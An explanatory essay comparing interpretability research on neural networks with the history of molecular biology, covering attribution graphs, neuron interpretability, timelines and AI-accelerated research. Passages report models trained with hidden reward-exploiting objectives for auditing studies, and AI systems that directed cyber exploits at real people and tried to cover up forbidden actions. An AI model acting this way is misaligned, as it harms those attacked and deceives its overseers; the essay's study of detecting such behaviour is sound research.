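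They began by training a second network to imitate the layers of neurons in the model. It had 30 million units, called features, of which only a few were active at a time, and many of these corresponded to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they added a correction for whatever the imitation got wrong, and held fixed the model's choice of which earlier words to draw on. The direct effect of one feature on another is then simple to calculate:

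effect = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

They removed the features with little influence on the answer and grouped similar ones, leaving a graph small enough for a person to read.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A direct path also led from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly reasoning in two steps and partly using an association. To test the graph, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the graph, because the graph predicted the new answer.

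Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried, and the published examples came from those successes. Even a successful graph captured only part of what the model did, and it did not explain why the model drew on some earlier words and not others. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours.

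Researchers at Anthropic have since looked for larger-scale organisation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. These concepts make up a small part of the model's internal activity, but it can report them, keep them active on request and use them in many kinds of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare the difference between these concepts and the rest of the activity to that between conscious and unconscious processing in people, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

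### Can researchers read individual neurons?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a second network because most interpretability researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how easy they were to interpret, and the median score was 0.

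In October 2026 Cammarata, who had worked on some of the early research, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neurons had one main job, when positive and negative activity were counted separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks that many neurons look confusing because they come to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", where those letters are not next to each other.

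Some of the evidence came from retraining InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer had made sense. Cammarata improved the network's design without changing its size or training data, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer. But Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job for a neuron.

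Others had reached similar conclusions from different measurements. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computations takes no more neurons than learned features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the channel that carries information between layers, but thinks it would cause too much interference among the neurons.

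In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the neurons of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step, the model's error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions, that model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The second result is more impressive because it requires an accurate description of what the neuron responds to, while random text is usually easy to rule out.

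Two posts from Anthropic later that month also supported using neurons to interpret models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

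The strongest challenge so far concerns the number of neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues had measured this in only one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

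| Model family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The original figure of 92.2% also left out a block of neurons that is always active in the model Tigges and colleagues tested. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, instead of 7.8%.

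These results do not contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, and inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately. A person might be able to understand any one of 286,000 neurons but not follow how they produce a single word together, a difficulty biologists also have with gene networks.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises another problem. The results may depend on the texts researchers used, and the behaviour that worries people most is likely to occur in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes testing the descriptions on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

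### Do separately trained networks become alike?

If every network were organised differently, researchers would have to start again with each one. Olah reports that every image network he had studied contained neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine detail, although in some of the largest these were split into more specialised types. He compares this recurrence to convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins independently evolved echolocation.

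Simon and colleagues collect broader evidence. Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks that start from different random weights often develop similar internal representations, meaning similar patterns of activity for the same inputs. As language models improve, their representations also become more like those of image models, despite the different kinds of training data.

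However, similarity is hard to define. One measure is whether two networks place the same items closest together, for example "cat" near "dog". Another compares the distances between all the items. Two networks can be similar by the first measure but not by the second. Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure, and they list the extent of convergence as an open problem. Networks can also perform the same task in different ways, as the models of the fly's visual system did.

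Many language models may resemble one another because they learn from much the same human writing, which is closer to common ancestry than to a general law. If so, findings from one model might not hold for a model trained on very different data, just as life on another planet might not use the same genetic code.

### Models with planted behaviour

Interpretability researchers can test their methods by training a model to behave in a particular way and asking someone else to identify the behavior. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective, and the one with access to neither did not. The successful teams also searched the training data, so their success was not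 due to interpretability alone.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, and found that this helped an auditor identify hidden behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, which someone who only asked the models questions could easily miss. Neurons were less impressive at detecting harmful text, where they did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

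Like the microprocessor study, these tests have known answers, but they use models much closer to the systems people want to understand. Their main weakness is that developers usually plant the behaviour in a short period of extra training. A harmful tendency that develops gradually during the main training may involve more of the network and be harder to find.

### How networks differ from cells

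Researchers can do many experiments on networks that biologists can only wish for, but networks are in some ways worse objects of study.

| | Cells and nervous systems | Artificial neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the parts | Partial and noisy | Complete and exact |
| Changing one part | Often slow, with side effects | Cheap, exact and reversible |
| Repeating the history | Rarely possible | Easy for small networks, very expensive for the largest |
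| Rule of change | Inferred from evidence | Known exactly |
| Lifetime of the object | Species last far longer than a research career | New models replace old ones within months |
| Source of the structure | Evolution in a natural environment | Training, largely on data that people produced |

The first three rows list large advantages. Randi and colleagues got many unclear results when they stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time. With an artificial network, a researcher can change any neuron, record the exact effect on every later one, and then restore the original. Researchers can also retrain networks to test explanations of how a structure arose. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had broader categories instead of mixtures of unrelated ones. Evolutionary biologists can seldom run similar experiments,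 and Lenski's experiment with bacteria has taken decades.

An experiment can be hard to interpret even when its measurements are exact. Hewitt's results show that the effect of a change can depend in complicated ways on its size and on what else changes.

Neural networks depend on human data, which is a problem for physics-style theories in particular. The training rule can be written on one line, but what a network learns also depends on the structure of language, images and everything people write about. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics needs a theory of data, and nobody has one that covers natural language. They also see an opportunity, because the structure inside a language model may reveal something about the people who wrote its training text.

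The rapid replacement of models is partly a choice. A network with public weights can be stored unchanged for decades, and interpretability researchers could agree to concentrate on a few, as the phage group agreed on seven phages. But people who worry about safety need to understand the newest systems, whose designs and abilities keep changing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to understand models completely by breaking them into parts, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes.

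## How long it took biology, and how long neural networks might take

Scientists took 31 years to get from the first physical estimate of a gene's size to the complete genetic code. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei dates the early period of mechanistic interpretability from 2014. If researchers needed 31 years from then to understand neural networks, they would succeed in 2045. Comparisons with other problems in biology would give very different dates.

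| Problem | Start | End | Years | Same interval from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The structure of haemoglobin | 1937, Perutz begins work | 1959, first three-dimensional structure | 22 | 2036 |
| How genes specify proteins | 1935, estimate of a gene's size | 1966, complete genetic code | 31 | 2045 |
| How strongly a repressor reduces expression | 1961, operon model | 2011, tested formula | 50 | 2064 |
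| A protein's shape from its sequence | 1957, Crick assumes that sequence determines shape | 2020, AlphaFold 2 | 63 | 2077 |
| A worm's neural activity from its wiring | 1986, first wiring diagram | Still open | 40 so far | After 2054 |

The start dates are partly a matter of choice. The 1935 paper was about mutations, and hardly anyone was looking for a genetic code before the discovery of the double helix in 1953. The code took 13 years counting from 1953, five counting from Nirenberg and Matthaei's experiment in 1961, and a hundred counting from Gregor Mendel's paper on heredity in 1866. The end dates are partly a matter of choice too, since Perutz had a structure for haemoglobin in 1959 but needed another 11 years to propose a detailed mechanism.

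For much of the time, researchers were either looking for a method or not working on the problem. Perutz worked on haemoglobin for 16 years before he showed that heavy atoms could solve the phase problem, and then needed only six more to get the first structure. In 1982 Gary Ackers, Alexander Johnson and Madeline Shea published a formula for a phage repressor, based on the same physics as the later formula for the lac operon. Almost 30 of the 50 years in the table therefore came after the theory was available.

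### Which problem is the right comparison?

One modest way to understand a neural network would be to list what each neuron responds to. The list would be a little like the table of the genetic code, but that table has only 64 entries, and nearly all organisms share it. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 11 years of full-time work, and would have to start again for the next model.

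Explaining how a model reaches a particular answer is more like finding the structure of haemoglobin. By 2025, 11 years after Amodei's starting date, Anthropic's researchers could explain a model's answers to some short prompts. Their graphs leave out a lot, and so did Perutz's first map of haemoglobin.

The 40 years of work on the worm are poor evidence about how long neural networks will take, even though the worm looks like the closest match for a whole network. The worm's wiring diagram lacks information that its nervous system depends on, whereas researchers who have a network's weights can calculate its activity exactly by running it. But they can't run it on every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. People who worry about safety want to know whether a model will do something harmful on a prompt that nobody has tried. Predicting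 a drug's rare side effects may be a better comparison for that problem, and companies still discover many of those effects only after large numbers of people have taken the drug.

### The problems that biologists did not solve

People compare AI with molecular biology because molecular biology succeeded, which makes the comparison too optimistic. Suppose that every open problem in science has the same small chance *h* of being solved each year, and that scientists posed a large number of them *T* years ago. The share they have solved by now is 1 − e^(−hT), and the average time those solutions took is

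average = 1/h − T e^(−hT) / (1 − e^(−hT))

If *h* is 1%, a problem takes 100 years on average. After 60 years scientists will have solved about 45% of the problems, and the solved ones will have taken an average of 27 years. A historian who studied only the solved problems would conclude that such problems take about 27 years, although more than half would still be open.

Molecular biologists were also lucky in the problem they chose. In the 1950s nobody knew how a sequence of bases specifies a protein, or how a cell controls which genes it uses. The answer to the first question fits in one small table. The second has a different answer for almost every gene, and biologists still don't know it for most of *E. coli*'s genes. In 1953 there was no good way to predict which question would be easier. Even Delbrück, who chose well when he studied phages, made a poor choice in *Phycomyces*.

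*E. coli* also stayed much the same while biologists studied it. In 2011, Garcia and Phillips could test their formula on the lac operators, half a century after Jacob and Monod proposed that an operator existed. AI developers keep changing their models, which sometimes weakens a method of studying them. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

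### Cheap experiments and physicists

Amodei points out that many experiments on neural networks do not need huge computing resources. He encourages neuroscientists in particular to switch fields, because data is much easier to get from artificial networks than from brains. But easy experiments save less time when researchers do not know what to measure, as Jonas and Kording's work on the microprocessor showed.

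Physicists already study neural networks, which might save the field about a decade compared with biology. Eleven years passed between Bohr's lecture in 1932 and the fluctuation test, and Delbrück spent several of them finding a suitable organism. But the presence of physicists alone is not a strong reason to expect quick results. Physicists have worked on neural networks since at least 1982, when John Hopfield published an influential model of memory, and 44 years later there is still no general theory of what networks learn.

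### AI as a researcher

Biologists had no AI to do research for them. Cammarata wants interpretability researchers to study a network's neurons and circuits directly, and to test their explanations with experiments "at agentic scale", meaning with large numbers of AI agents. Spending one minute on each neuron would take a person a whole career, but thousands of agents could do it quickly. The proposal depends on Cammarata's disputed view that most neurons are already understandable, and if they aren't, the agents could produce a million misleading descriptions.

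How much AI can help depends on how much of the work it can do. If it makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI does half of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast and takes 17 years instead of 31. If it does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes less than nine years.

AI can already do a large share of some theoretical work. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems, each of which takes a leading physicist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in September. Soon afterwards, GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90%. When the researchers showed it the official solutions to the problems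 it seemed to have missed, it found mistakes in those solutions, and its true score was 49 out of 50. Each correct answer needed only one prompt from a person and cost less than $3 on average. Another physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations.

Learning mechanics involves similar calculations, so it may advance quickly. But Raju's problems had definite answers, and Kagan-Kans cautions that some of the biggest questions in physics are so open that nobody knows how soon AI can help with them. With the genetic code, faster calculation might only have produced more elegant wrong answers. Gamow and Crick easily calculated that their codes gave 20 amino acids, but the codes were wrong, and it took an experiment to settle the question. AI agents are better placed with neural networks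 than they would have been with cells, because they can run many of the experiments themselves.

### How much faster is AI research already?

The best measurement of a change in speed comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

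The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

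Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power as well as from better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute half. If total progress doubles while computing power grows as before, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from one half to one and a half, which is a threefold increase. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model,

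rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the rate of discovery without more computing power. Cotra puts the required factor at four to nine at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten now, because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

If interpretability researchers also became ten times as productive, and the same formula applied, their field would move about 3.2 times as fast. A 31-year problem would then take about ten years. METR's evidence does not show that this is happening, because it comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Interpretability researchers often have to judge whether an explanation is good, with no agreed way to score it. But they may need less computing power than people who train new models, in which case extra labour would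 help them more.

### Less time to use the results

The same acceleration brings powerful AI closer. In 2025, Amodei described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" and expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

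Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if the next year's worth of progress takes six months, and each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which never add up to more than 12 months. In practice something would eventually slow this down. Drug research became less productive for decades even as its tools improved enormously. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

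Suppose that researchers need *U* years at the old speed to understand AI well enough, and that dangerous AI is *D* years away at the old speed. If understanding becomes *u* times faster and AI development *d* times faster, understanding comes first only if

u/d > U/D

If *U* is eight years and *D* is four, understanding still comes too late when both fields speed up tenfold. Interpretability would have to speed up more than twice as much as AI development. Slowing development also works, since it lowers *d*. Amodei argued in 2025 that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of that lead to work on interpretability.

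In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares expects understanding to lose this race because anyone who figures out how a model works will notice ways to make it more capable, probably before they learn how to control it. The research on learning rates partly supports him, since it has so far been used mainly to train large models more cheaply. But trial and error has worked so well for developers that a principled theory would have to improve a great deal before it made much difference to the most capable models. Better models can also be easier to understand, as Cammarata's improved version of the image model InceptionV1 was.

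AI might also produce a science of neural networks that people cannot follow. Malone (2026) raises the same worry about physics in *AI's black box problem*. AlphaFold already predicts protein structures without giving biologists a theory of folding. Raju and his colleagues could confirm GPT-6 Astra's corrections because the problems were within their expertise, but a much longer argument about a much larger system would be harder to check. People can test an explanation without following every step, by using it to predict what happens when they change the network. That would catch many mistakes, but would be less reassuring if the AI that supplied the explanation also chose the tests.

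### Anthropic's target for 2027

In 2025 Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a full "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in even very advanced models, within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Both forecasts are much earlier than most dates in the table.

Anthropic does not appear to be close to the first target. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much of its time investigating the causes of such incidents. Reliable detection would presumably have caught more of these problems in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still lists how well developers can see inside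 a model as one factor in whether they will lose control of it.

Like Anthropic's team, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from complete understanding to near-term safety work, and it did so a year earlier. Its December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards solving practical problems directly. This may be a quicker way to reach Amodei's target, though it looks like a retreat from principled science. Researchers don't need to understand how a whole model works to build a monitor that detects when it is hiding something, just as doctors used blood pressure to predict strokes long before they understood what raises it.

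Even if Anthropic reached the target, it would be hard to prove, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Ecologists have a similar difficulty when they count wild animals, and they solve it by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times. Suppose that interpretability finds 20 problems in a model, ordinary testing finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. If the two methods are independent, the total is about

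20 × 30 / 12 = 50

and interpretability has found 40% of them. But the two methods probably both find the obvious problems and miss the subtle ones. The true total would then be higher than 50, and interpretability's share lower than 40%.
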